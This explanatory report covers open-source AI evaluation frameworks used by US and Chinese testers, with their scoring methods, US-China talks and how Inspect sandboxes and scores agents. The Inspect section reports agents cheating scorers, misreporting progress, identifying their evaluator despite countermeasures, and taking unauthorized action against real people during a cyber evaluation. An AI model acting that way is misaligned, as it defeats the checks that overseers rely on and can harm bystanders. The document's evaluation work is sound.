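# Open-source AI evaluation frameworks shared by the United States and China

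## What an AI evaluation framework is and why rivals might share one

An AI evaluation framework, which programmers also call a harness, is software that gives an AI model test questions or tasks, scores its answers and keeps a record of the test. AI companies use frameworks to check a model during training and to report results when they release it. Government institutes and independent testers use them to find out what a model can do, including what harm it could help someone cause. Several popular frameworks are open source, so anyone may download, read, change and run the code. American and Chinese evaluators can therefore use the same software even while the US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

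Evaluators need such software because there are so many tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a full assessment of one language model can take dozens or even hundreds of benchmarks, according to the OpenCompass Team's *OpenCompass* (2026), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each benchmark has its own file format, question phrasing and marking rule. Without a framework, an evaluator has to write separate code for each one, and two evaluators who do this independently will probably make different choices.

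### From a data file to a published score

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. An entry in such a benchmark's data file might contain the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", four options (A oxygen, B nitrogen, C argon, D carbon dioxide) and the correct letter, B. The framework uses a template to turn this entry into a prompt, the exact text that the model receives. The template supplies the words around the question. It may add an instruction to reply with one letter, and it may put a few solved questions first as examples.

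The framework then makes a model call, sending the prompt to the model, which runs either on the evaluator's own machines or on the developer's, accessed over the internet. The call also includes settings such as the maximum length of the answer and the "temperature", a number that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Suppose the model replies that nitrogen accounts for about 78 per cent of the air, so the answer is B.

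When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a sentence such as "The answer is B", the framework has to extract the letter before it can compare it with the stored answer. It might do this by searching for a capital letter after the words "answer is". A match earns one point, and anything else earns none. The average over all the questions is the figure that appears in a company's announcement or on a public ranking. For essays, a second language model, known as a model judge, can do the marking. For some multiple-choice tests, the framework compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

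During the run, the framework also writes a log, which records the settings, prompts, outputs and scores. If the model had replied only "Nitrogen", a human marker would have accepted the answer, but the framework would have scored it zero because the search pattern would have found no letter. The log lets a reader distinguish this scoring error from a wrong answer, which the final percentage alone does not.

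The example also shows why evaluators need a separate word, "task", for a benchmark as written for one framework, including its data, prompt, settings and scoring rule. Two frameworks may both offer MMLU but have different MMLU tasks, only one of which accepts "Nitrogen".

### Three frameworks and their makers

The oldest of the three frameworks is lm-evaluation-harness. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that volunteers started online in 2020, began writing it that year and issued the first numbered release in 2021. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the code, including for profit, as long as they keep the copyright notice. EleutherAI explains the framework's purpose in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which starts with three practical problems: models are sensitive to small changes in the test set-up, researchers struggle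 to compare methods fairly, and published results often cannot be reproduced. The framework is meant to let outsiders repeat evaluations and add new ones.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released OpenCompass in July 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives much the same freedoms as the MIT licence and adds an explicit grant of patent rights. The OpenCompass Team describe it as a tool for both universities and companies, with support for more than 100 datasets in fields such as science, code and reasoning. A main aim was to run large evaluations quickly, so OpenCompass splits them into small jobs that run in parallel, and it has built-in support for Chinese cloud services such as Alibaba's and Volcengine.

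Inspect comes from a third country, the United Kingdom. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, published it under the MIT licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first safety-testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use, and listed start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments among its intended users. It was meant to test, among other things, a model's knowledge, reasoning and "autonomous capabilities", meaning what the model can do on its own. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said that open projects including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia had inspired the decision to publish the code.

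Neither licence limits use by nationality, so a laboratory in Beijing can run Inspect and an American agency can run OpenCompass without permission from the developers in London and Shanghai. Inspect's British origin does not make it neutral, however, because Britain is a close ally of the United States.

### Who tests models in each country

The US government's main AI evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks with China, says CAISI has the most expertise in testing advanced models within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a model's release. Its freedom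 to publish is also in doubt, because administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order.

Some American tests are secret, so foreign evaluators would not see the questions even if they used the same framework as the US agencies. The June order provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which security agencies lead in coordination with CAISI. According to Asia Society, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024.

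Private testers work more openly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studies the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can finish without help. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the results.

China has several evaluators but no single equivalent of CAISI. Shanghai AI Laboratory maintains OpenCompass and uses it to test models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute with government backing, runs its own evaluation platform. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests products for both industry and the state. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, focuses on safety and the risks of the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that appeared in early 2025, links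 existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT. It serves as a point of contact for foreign safety institutes, but Asia Society judges that Beijing still lacks an evaluator with clear authority over the risks of frontier models.

The official AI evaluators of the United States and China share no regular forum. China was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when governments launched it in November 2024, an absence that MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Public code is one of the few places where work by testers from both countries already appears together.

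### Where the official talks stand

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, but by late November they had announced no common testing method. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on further rounds and a channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S.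 agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" and puts the next round in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explicitly mentioned testing, saying that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the agreement in its title as the outcome on AI and doesn't mention an exchange of testing methods. The leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

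Specialists in both countries want US-China talks to cover AI testing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, collects Chinese proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation as one of several narrow areas where interests overlap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports exchanging evaluation methods, but only on strictly reciprocal terms, and warns that China would not accept a passive role in review frameworks that the United States alone defines. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each government show the other its testing protocols and tools without asking for anything in return.

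Two accounts of the previous round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, disagree about what went wrong, but both conclude that people who know how to evaluate models must attend future talks. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, while Asia Society describes generalists on both sides.

Washington would also sign only certain kinds of agreement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. An open-source framework avoids this problem because evaluators can adopt it individually, without a treaty or joint institution. But it does not resolve Cai's worry, because whoever maintains a framework also chooses its default prompts and scoring rules, and users who keep those defaults accept the maintainer's method.

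### Four levels of convergence

Methodological convergence means that evaluators come to use the same tests, procedures and scoring rules, not just the same software. Two evaluators may share any of four things, which are worth distinguishing because evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the others.

| Level | What the two sides have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same software | Both run the same framework | Every question they ask |
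| Same test items | Both put the same questions or tasks to their models | Prompt wording, solved examples, settings, marking |
| Same procedure | Both also use the same prompts, settings, answer extraction and scoring rule | The model version, the hardware, chance |
| Agreeing results | Both test the same model and get the same score, within a stated margin | How they interpret the score and what they do about it |

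An American agency could use Inspect to test hacking skills in English, while a Chinese laboratory used it to test knowledge of Chinese law. They would share software and nothing else in the table. If both ran the question about the atmosphere, they would also share a test item, but their scores could still differ if only one of them accepted the one-word reply "Nitrogen". The questions in a translated benchmark correspond to the originals, but a model may find them easier in one language than in the other, so it is safer to treat the translation as a different set of items until someone has checked.

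How closely the two sides' scores should agree depends partly on whether they use the same questions. If a model answers 70 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of the score (its typical chance variation) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Two evaluators who each draw their own 1,000 questions from the pool should then expect their scores to differ by up to about 4 points in 95 per cent of cases, even if they do everything else alike. If they use the same 1,000 questions, the only remaining sources of variation are randomness in the model's output and small numerical differences between machines, so a gap of 4 points would be a reason to look for a difference in procedure.

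Two evaluators can reach a later level without reaching the earlier ones. Two teams can write separate code from the same published description and get the same score, and two faulty procedures can agree by accident. Each level also requires different evidence. An evaluator's documentation may be enough to show which framework it runs. Showing that two evaluators follow the same procedure requires their task files and settings, and showing that their results agree requires parallel runs on the same version of a model.

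## How lm-evaluation-harness and OpenCompass turn a question into a score

Both lm-evaluation-harness and OpenCompass take the prompt wording and the scoring rule from a settings file. They differ mainly in how they handle answers that a simple rule cannot parse and in how they distribute a large evaluation across many machines.

### The task file in lm-evaluation-harness

A task in lm-evaluation-harness is usually a short file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The file names a dataset, which the framework downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, or reads from a local copy. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes three further fields that control what happens to each entry. One holds the template for the prompt, another lists the answer options, and the last identifies the correct answer. With a common template, the question about the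 Earth's atmosphere reaches the model as this text:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

The task file also sets the request type, which determines what the model returns. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists four types. A "multiple_choice" request returns the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt, and a "loglikelihood" request does the same for a single continuation. A "loglikelihood_rolling" request returns the probability of a whole text, which shows how well the model predicts ordinary prose. With "generate_until", the default, the model writes freely until it produces a specified stop sequence, such as a blank line.

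One dataset can therefore support several quite different tests. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* describes four ready-made layouts in version 0.5 of the framework, which EleutherAI released as a preview in 2026 while 0.4.12 was the stable version. An evaluator can switch between the layouts by adding a suffix to the task's name.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the framework scores |
|---|---|---|
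| mcqa | The question and lettered options | The probability of each letter |
| cloze | The question only | The probability of each option's full text |
| generate | The question, lettered options and an instruction to end with "The best answer is" and a letter | The letter in the model's written reply |
| cot | The question and an instruction to reason step by step | The final answer in the model's written reply |

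The layout of a question can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* compares the cloze layout with the lettered one on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 per cent with cloze prompts and 72.4 per cent with letters. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2 per cent to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. The gap between the two models was therefore 9.9 points with cloze prompts and 46.5 points with letters.

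EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) sets out an order of priority for choosing the default procedure. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, the maintainers use that. Otherwise they use a clear official implementation of the benchmark, then whatever evaluators widely agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. EleutherAI discourages comparing scores across papers but expects people to do it anyway, and says that following common practice reduces the harm.

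### Solved examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means including solved examples in the prompt. lm-evaluation-harness includes none by default. If an evaluator asks for five, the framework draws them at random from the part of the dataset specified in the task file, unless the file calls for the first five or lists particular examples. The draw starts from a fixed number, or seed, which is 1234 by default, according to EleutherAI's *CLI Reference*. Two evaluators with the same data, software and settings should therefore get the same five examples.

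Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. A "chat template" adds these markers to a prompt, but lm-evaluation-harness applies the template only on request. It then presents each solved example as an earlier exchange in the conversation, unless the user chooses to keep the examples together in one block. The user can also add a general instruction at the start. These options change the text the model receives but not the task's name, so the name alone does not identify the exact prompt used in a test.

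### Log-likelihood scoring

A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. In log-likelihood scoring, the framework uses these probabilities directly. It attaches an option to the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens. For an option made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

S = log P(y₁ | prompt) + log P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

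The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a score closer to zero means the option is more probable. The model earns the point if the correct option has the highest score.

If the options are the letters A to D and the model gives B a probability of 0.8, S for B is log 0.8, or about −0.22. No other letter can score higher, because only 0.2 of the probability remains. The model gets the point even if it would have begun a freely written reply with "Nitrogen", because the framework doesn't have to find a letter in a sentence.

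Full-text options are harder to compare because they vary in length. Each extra token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Option | S | Characters | S per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | −2.4 | 6 | −0.40 |
| Nitrogen | −2.8 | 8 | −0.35 |
| Argon | −4.5 | 5 | −0.90 |
| Carbon dioxide | −7.0 | 14 | −0.50 |

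The model picks oxygen on the raw scores and gets no point. Dividing each score by the option's length makes nitrogen the winner. lm-evaluation-harness reports both results for multiple-choice tasks, as "acc" and "acc_norm", so this question would count as wrong under "acc" and right under "acc_norm". Dividing by length does not always help. If carbon dioxide, the longest option, had scored −4.2 instead of −7.0, it would have won with −0.30 per character.

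Evaluators can measure length in several ways. When OpenAI tested GPT-3, it divided each option's score by the option's number of tokens for most tasks, but EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* rejects this method because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the options the scores in the table, and "oxygen" is one token for both. If "nitrogen" is two tokens for the first model and one for the second, its average is −1.4 for the first, which is higher than oxygen's −2.4, and −2.8 for the second, which is lower. The models then get different marks even though they gave the options the same scores before the division.

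Another method subtracts the probability that the option would have without the question. This corrects for phrases that are common in any context, but it needs an extra call to the model. OpenAI used it for only three of GPT-3's benchmarks, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason OpenAI gave for choosing those three was that the scores improved.

EleutherAI's documents define "acc_norm" in two ways. *Multiple Choice Normalization* divides an answer's score by its length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, whereas the code in *Metrics*, which covers the 0.5 preview, divides by characters and has a separate "acc_bytes" measure. The two give the same result for plain English, where each letter takes one byte. A Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so the two definitions can favor different answers when a question mixes scripts. Suppose a Chinese version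 of the atmosphere question offers 氮气 (nitrogen) with a score of −3.0 and "CO2" with −2.4. Dividing by characters gives nitrogen −1.5 and CO2 −0.8, so CO2 wins. Dividing by bytes gives nitrogen −0.5 and leaves CO2 at −0.8, so nitrogen wins. An evaluator working with Chinese benchmarks needs to check which definition the installed version uses.

A more basic limit on log-likelihood scoring is that it requires the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, which many companies do not provide through their online services. EleutherAI lists the Anthropic interfaces and OpenAI's chat interface as supporting generation only. Models that can be downloaded and run locally support every request type. Comparing a closed American model with a downloadable Chinese one by the same procedure therefore usually requires having both generate their answers.

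### Generation-based scoring and answer filters

In generation-based scoring, the difficulty is finding the answer in the model's reply rather than comparing probabilities. lm-evaluation-harness does this with filters, which EleutherAI's *Filters* describes as processing steps between the model's output and the score. A filter can remove spaces, convert text to lower case or search for a pattern such as "The best answer is" followed by a letter.

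Suppose the model replies, "Nitrogen accounts for about 78 per cent of the air, so the answer is B." A filter that requires the words "The best answer is" finds nothing, and the model gets no point. A looser filter that searches for "answer is" finds the B. A task can apply both filters to the same replies and report a separate score for each. A large gap between them suggests that the model often reaches the right answer but does not give it in the requested format.

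Filters can also combine several attempts. In one EleutherAI example, the model answers each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 64 times. The framework separately scores the first answer, the most common answer among the first 8, and the most common among all 64. Two rival developers could therefore both report a GSM8K score from the same framework when one used the first answer and the other used the most common of 64.

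Unlike multiple-choice tasks, generation tasks have no default metric, so the task file must specify one, directly or through a ready-made format. The usual choice is exact match, with optional settings to ignore capitalization or punctuation. A model can also judge the answers, but EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* treats this as custom scoring that the evaluator must configure explicitly.

### Models that reason before they answer

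Reasoning models write out long working before their final answer, so a filter can extract the wrong answer. On the atmosphere question, the working might include "people often think the answer is A, because we breathe oxygen". A filter that takes the first match would record A, even though the model's final answer is B.

EleutherAI added a fix in July 2025. The user specifies the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and the framework discards everything up to that marker before applying the filters. *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes, lists the change under version 0.4.9.1, along with a setting that turns on reasoning mode for models that have it.

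Version 0.4.12, from May 2026, requires users who turn on reasoning to supply the marker and no longer lets them combine reasoning with log-likelihood scoring (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). Log-likelihood scoring measures the probability of each option immediately after the prompt, before the model can reason. Earlier versions accepted these setups without an error message, so an evaluator could have published a faulty score unknowingly. The same release stopped passing a task's stop sequences to reasoning models that run on vLLM, a program for running models quickly, because a sequence that sensibly ends a short answer, such as a blank line, can also occur in the middle of a model's reasoning.

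### What a task's version number covers

Task files change as contributors find mistakes, so each file can carry a version number. Under EleutherAI's rule, contributors should raise the number after any change that makes new results incomparable with earlier ones, and describe the change in the task's notes.

The changes can be substantial. In 2025 the maintainers switched MMLU to a different copy of the data and raised the default limit on answer length for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Sutawika and colleagues report that in version 0.4.12 the maintainers fixed a processing step for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, that had corrupted answers containing brackets. They also repaired the prompt for RACE, a reading test, which had omitted the body of the question, so RACE scores from before and after the repair measure rather different things.

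A task's version number does not cover the whole procedure, however. Version 0.4.9 of lm-evaluation-harness set the default temperature to zero for two of the programs that run models, and that setting is in the framework, not the task file. EleutherAI also warns that vLLM, a program that runs models, sometimes gives different results from Hugging Face's own software, which EleutherAI treats as the reference. It provides a script for comparing the two. To repeat a run, an evaluator needs the versions of the framework and the task, the program that ran the model and every setting the user changed.

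### How OpenCompass divides the work

OpenCompass uses similar components but has more features for running large jobs. Users configure it through Python files or the command line. According to the Shanghai team's May 2026 paper, *OpenCompass*, each dataset's configuration has three parts, which specify how to load the data, obtain answers and mark them. For the atmosphere question, a component called the retriever selects any solved examples, and a prompt template combines them with the question and its options. The template can also include earlier turns of a conversation if someone has written them in advance.

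The framework then pairs every model with every dataset, so testing 4 models on 25 datasets produces 100 pairs. A partitioner splits these into independent jobs based on the number of available workers or the size of the dataset, and gives each job its own output file. The atmosphere question might be in a job with a few hundred others from the same benchmark.

Another component, the runner, sends the jobs to the machines. It translates each job into the computing cluster's commands, tracks its progress and can retry it if it fails. It can use a single local machine or the supported Chinese clouds, so evaluators can move between them without rewriting the test.

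OpenCompass separates answering from marking. An inference job loads the model, sends it the prompts and saves its replies. The model can run through Hugging Face's software, a faster program such as vLLM or LMDeploy, or a company's online interface. An evaluation job later opens the saved replies, tidies them, compares them with the correct answers and calculates a score. An evaluator who finds a fault in the marking rule can therefore correct it and mark the replies again without rerunning the model. lm-evaluation-harness has a similar option that saves the outputs without scoring them.

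Finally, the summarizer collects the scores into a table. When a benchmark has many parts, the way the user combines them can change the headline number. If a model gets 90 per cent on a subject with 100 questions and 60 per cent on one with 900, averaging the two subject scores gives 75 per cent, while pooling all the questions gives 63 per cent. For MMLU, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* treats pooling as the correct method and says the choice shifts results by several points.

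### Perplexity for base models, generation for chat models

How OpenCompass obtains an answer depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, and evaluators generally score it by perplexity. A chat model has also been trained to follow instructions, so evaluators commonly let it write an answer.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. In the standard definition, a text of n tokens with log-likelihood S has a perplexity of exp(−S/n), and the option with the lowest perplexity is chosen. When perplexity is computed on the options alone, this is equivalent to dividing each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, the method that EleutherAI avoids. In the earlier example, if "nitrogen" is two tokens, its perplexity is exp(1.4), or about 4.1, and it is chosen over "oxygen" at exp(2.4), or about 11.0. If "nitrogen" is one token, its perplexity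 is about 16.4 and "oxygen" is chosen. "Log-likelihood" in one evaluator's paper and "perplexity" in another's may therefore refer to nearly the same procedure or to procedures that pick different answers, depending on how each handles length.

The split also makes it risky to compare a base model with the chat model built from it, because part of any difference between their scores may come from the change of method. The base model chooses among fixed options, while the chat model has to produce a reply that the marking software can read.

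### Rules, judges and the cascade

OpenCompass has three types of scoring tools, which it calls evaluators. The rule-based evaluators, which resemble the filters in lm-evaluation-harness, extract an option letter, search for a pattern, check whether two mathematical formulas match, or calculate a standard measure of overlap between texts. They need little computing power and give the same result every time.

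A model judge is more flexible than rules. OpenCompass sends the judge the reply with a structured prompt and uses its verdict as the mark. The *OpenCompass* paper recommends this method for factual answers too complicated for rules, and for open-ended work such as creative writing. For open-ended work, the judge compares the reply with one from a leading closed model on qualities such as relevance, fluency and logic. The score then depends on both the judge and the model that wrote the comparison text, so a second evaluator would need both models to repeat the procedure exactly.

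The cascade evaluator combines rules with a judge. In its cascaded mode, it first applies the rules to every answer, then sends the judge only the answers that the rules rejected. The judge can therefore mark the one-word reply "Nitrogen" correct by matching it to option B.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the rules mark 700 answers correct. The judge then reviews the other 300 and marks 60 correct. OpenCompass counts 760 correct answers, so the score is 76 per cent instead of the 70 per cent that rules alone would have given.

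The judge can only raise the score, because it never reviews the 700 answers that the rules accepted. If R is the set of answers the rules accept, J the set the judge accepts, and N the number of questions, the score is |R ∪ J| / N, which is at least |R| / N.

In the parallel mode, the judge reviews all 1,000 answers, but an answer still counts as correct if either the rules or the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts the same 60 answers as before, plus 680 of the 700 that the rules accepted. The model would score 74 per cent from the judge alone and 70 from the rules alone, but the combined score is again 76, because the 20 answers that only the rules accepted still count as correct. If the judge's verdicts stay the same, the parallel mode needs 1,000 judge calls instead of 300 to produce the same combined score. Its advantage is that it also shows where the judge rejects answers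 that the rules accepted, which can help an evaluator find faulty rules.

This design rejects fewer right answers than either marker alone, because both must reject an answer for it to fail, but it accepts more wrong ones, because either marker can pass an answer. Suppose the rules reject 10 per cent of right answers and accept 1 per cent of wrong ones, and the judge gets 5 per cent of each wrong. If their errors are independent, the cascade rejects 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of right answers and accepts 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent, of wrong ones.

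| Share of answers that are truly right | Score from rules alone | Score from the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.8% | 76.1% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 24.7% |

With these error rates, the cascade scores the strong model much more accurately than the rules alone, because the judge recovers correct but clumsily worded answers that the rules missed. It overstates the weak model's score by almost 5 points, because that model gives more wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake. The measured gap between the two models is therefore about 51 points, compared with a true gap of 55.

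The Shanghai team limits the cascade to questions with objectively correct answers. In both modes, OpenCompass reports accuracy for the rules, for the judge and for the two combined. If an evaluator publishes all three figures, readers can see how much of the score came from the judge and compare the rule-based part with a result from a framework that used no judge.

### The two frameworks compared

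| | lm-evaluation-harness | OpenCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring defaults | Multiple-choice tasks: log-likelihood, raw and divided by length. Generation tasks: the task file specifies a measure | Generally perplexity for base models and generation for chat models; the dataset's configuration sets the marking method |
| Prompt control | Templates in the task file; four ready-made formats in the 0.5 preview; chat template on request | Templates in the dataset's configuration; a retriever for solved examples; prewritten conversation turns |
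| Model judge | Possible through custom scoring | Built in, alone or in a cascade with rules |
| Hardware and clouds | Nvidia, Intel, Amazon and Apple chips, among others; company interfaces; no built-in support for spreading one run over several machines | Local machines and clusters, with built-in support for Alibaba's and Volcengine's clouds; company interfaces |
| What it records | Scores with standard errors, if the user sets an output location; prompts and replies only if the user also asks for them | Replies, marking results and job logs, plus a summary table |

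Differences in hardware support may not matter much to a small team with one machine, but the recording defaults matter to everyone, because an evaluator who forgets to save the samples in lm-evaluation-harness cannot check the scoring later.

### What OpenCompass does not cover

In May 2026, the Shanghai team listed several limits of OpenCompass. It handled only text, and the team left evaluating multi-turn dialogue to future work. Because of the restriction to text, OpenCompass supports, for example, only the questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, so its result is not a score on the full exam. The team also wanted better scheduling, because the framework could not mark one dataset while the model was answering the next.

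The OpenCompass group partly fills this gap with VLMEvalKit, a separate open-source toolkit for models that accept images. The main OpenCompass code has some support for dialogue through its settings for MT-Bench, a test made up of two-turn conversations, but the team still describes general support as a plan. EleutherAI added image input to lm-evaluation-harness as a prototype in September 2024, and its *Language Model Evaluation Harness* directs users who need more to lmms-eval, a project that began as a copy of the harness's code.

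## How Inspect tests AI agents and records what they did

A typical test in lm-evaluation-harness or OpenCompass ends when the model has answered a question. Testing an agent takes longer because an agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each command can change the computer the next one runs on. If an agent deletes a file in its third step, the file is missing in its fourth, so two runs that start identically can end quite differently.

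The marking software also has to check the agent's work, because an agent told to repair a program may report success while the program is still broken. The agent needs a computer where its commands can do no harm, and a stopping point, because a model can get stuck and keep trying. Even an accurate score leaves out much of how the agent behaved. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by UK AISI researchers, points out that models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

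### The dataset and the task

An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's main documentation. The dataset holds the test items, which Inspect calls samples. The solver produces an answer to each sample, and the scorer grades the answer. The solver can be a single model call for an exam question, but for an agent it is a program that calls the model repeatedly.

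A small invented task illustrates the parts. The agent has to fix a function in the file mean.py that should return the average of a list of numbers but divides by the wrong number.

```
sample = Sample(
    input="The function in mean.py should average a list. Fix it.",
    target="4.0",
    files={"mean.py": "def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)"},
)

Task(
    dataset=[sample],
    solver=react(tools=[bash(), text_editor()]),
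    scorer=check_mean(),
    sandbox="docker",
    epochs=5,
    message_limit=30,
)
```

The input is the instruction to the model, and the target is the result the scorer checks for. Inspect copies the listed file into the agent's computer before the run. Given the numbers 2, 4 and 6, the faulty function returns 6.0 (12 / 2) instead of the correct 4.0 (12 / 3).

### The agent and its tools

A scaffold is the code that turns a model into an agent. It includes the agent's tools, its limits and the loop that keeps it working. Inspect's built-in scaffold, react(), has the model reason about what to do, call a tool, read the result and repeat until it submits an answer.

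The model itself only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a request that names the tool and says what to do with it. Inspect carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model receives at its next turn. A successful run on mean.py might go like this:

| Turn | The model's request | The result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print mean.py, using the command line | The faulty code |
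| 2 | Replace "len(xs) - 1" with "len(xs)", using the text editor | Confirmation of the edit |
| 3 | Run the function on 1, 2 and 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Submit "I corrected the divisor" | The run ends and scoring begins |

Inspect also has ready-made tools for running Python, searching the web and operating a computer through its screen. Evaluators can write their own scaffold or run a commercial coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI inside Inspect. A person can also attempt the same task, so evaluators can compare the model's result with a human's.

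### The sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where the tested agent runs commands. The example uses Docker, a program that creates "containers", small Linux environments separated from the rest of the machine. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, as UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. The scorer's code and the target also stay outside, so the agent cannot find the expected answer by searching the sandbox's files. Each sample gets its own sandbox, which prevents one run from disturbing another.

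UK AISI's *Sandboxing* says that if the evaluator provides no Docker settings, Inspect uses a standard Python environment and blocks network access. Custom settings replace all the defaults, including the network block, so an evaluator who only wanted to give the container more memory could accidentally give the agent internet access. The block covers only the sandbox, so a web search tool that runs outside it still works.

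The standard environment can also change. Inspect identifies it by a label, and the environment's publisher can reuse that label for a newer version. Two evaluators who run mean.py a year apart with identical settings may therefore give their agents different software. To prevent this, an evaluator can specify the environment by a digest, a code that identifies one exact version.

How much isolation an agent needs depends on the test. UK AISI separately considers which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the agent can reach over a network. A container with no network is enough for mean.py, but a hacking test may need several connected machines. For high-risk work, UK AISI recommends full virtual machines, which are harder to break out of than containers. Its documentation warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container.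 Inspect also has a "local" setting, which runs commands directly on the evaluator's computer without a sandbox.

UK AISI has itself had trouble isolating agents. *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes an experiment from April 2026 in which an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. Later that year, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations. In October the institute described changes to its evaluation security and said that work remained.

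### Scoring and repeated runs

In the example, check_mean() stands for a few lines of code that the evaluator writes. After the agent submits, this code runs the repaired function on 2, 4 and 6 inside the sandbox and compares the result with the target, 4.0. The agent's description of its work does not affect the score.

An agent could cheat this scorer by replacing the whole function with "return 4.0". The evaluator could prevent this by testing several lists. Cheating is common in practice. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

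Inspect's ready-made scorers can be even weaker. For example, includes() gives a point if the target appears anywhere in the submitted answer. UK AISI's documentation uses it in a sample that asks whether a file named bar.txt exists. The target is "Yes", so an agent that guesses "Yes" without looking gets the point.

Inspect can use a model to grade answers that need judgement. The tested model grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model. Two models tested with this default therefore have different graders, which may account for part of the difference between their scores.

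Because agents' runs vary so much, evaluators often repeat them. In Inspect, each repetition is an epoch, and the example has five. If the agent repairs mean.py in three of them, its average score is 60 per cent, but an evaluator could also report that it solved the task at least once. The second measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and the runs are independent, its expected pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent.

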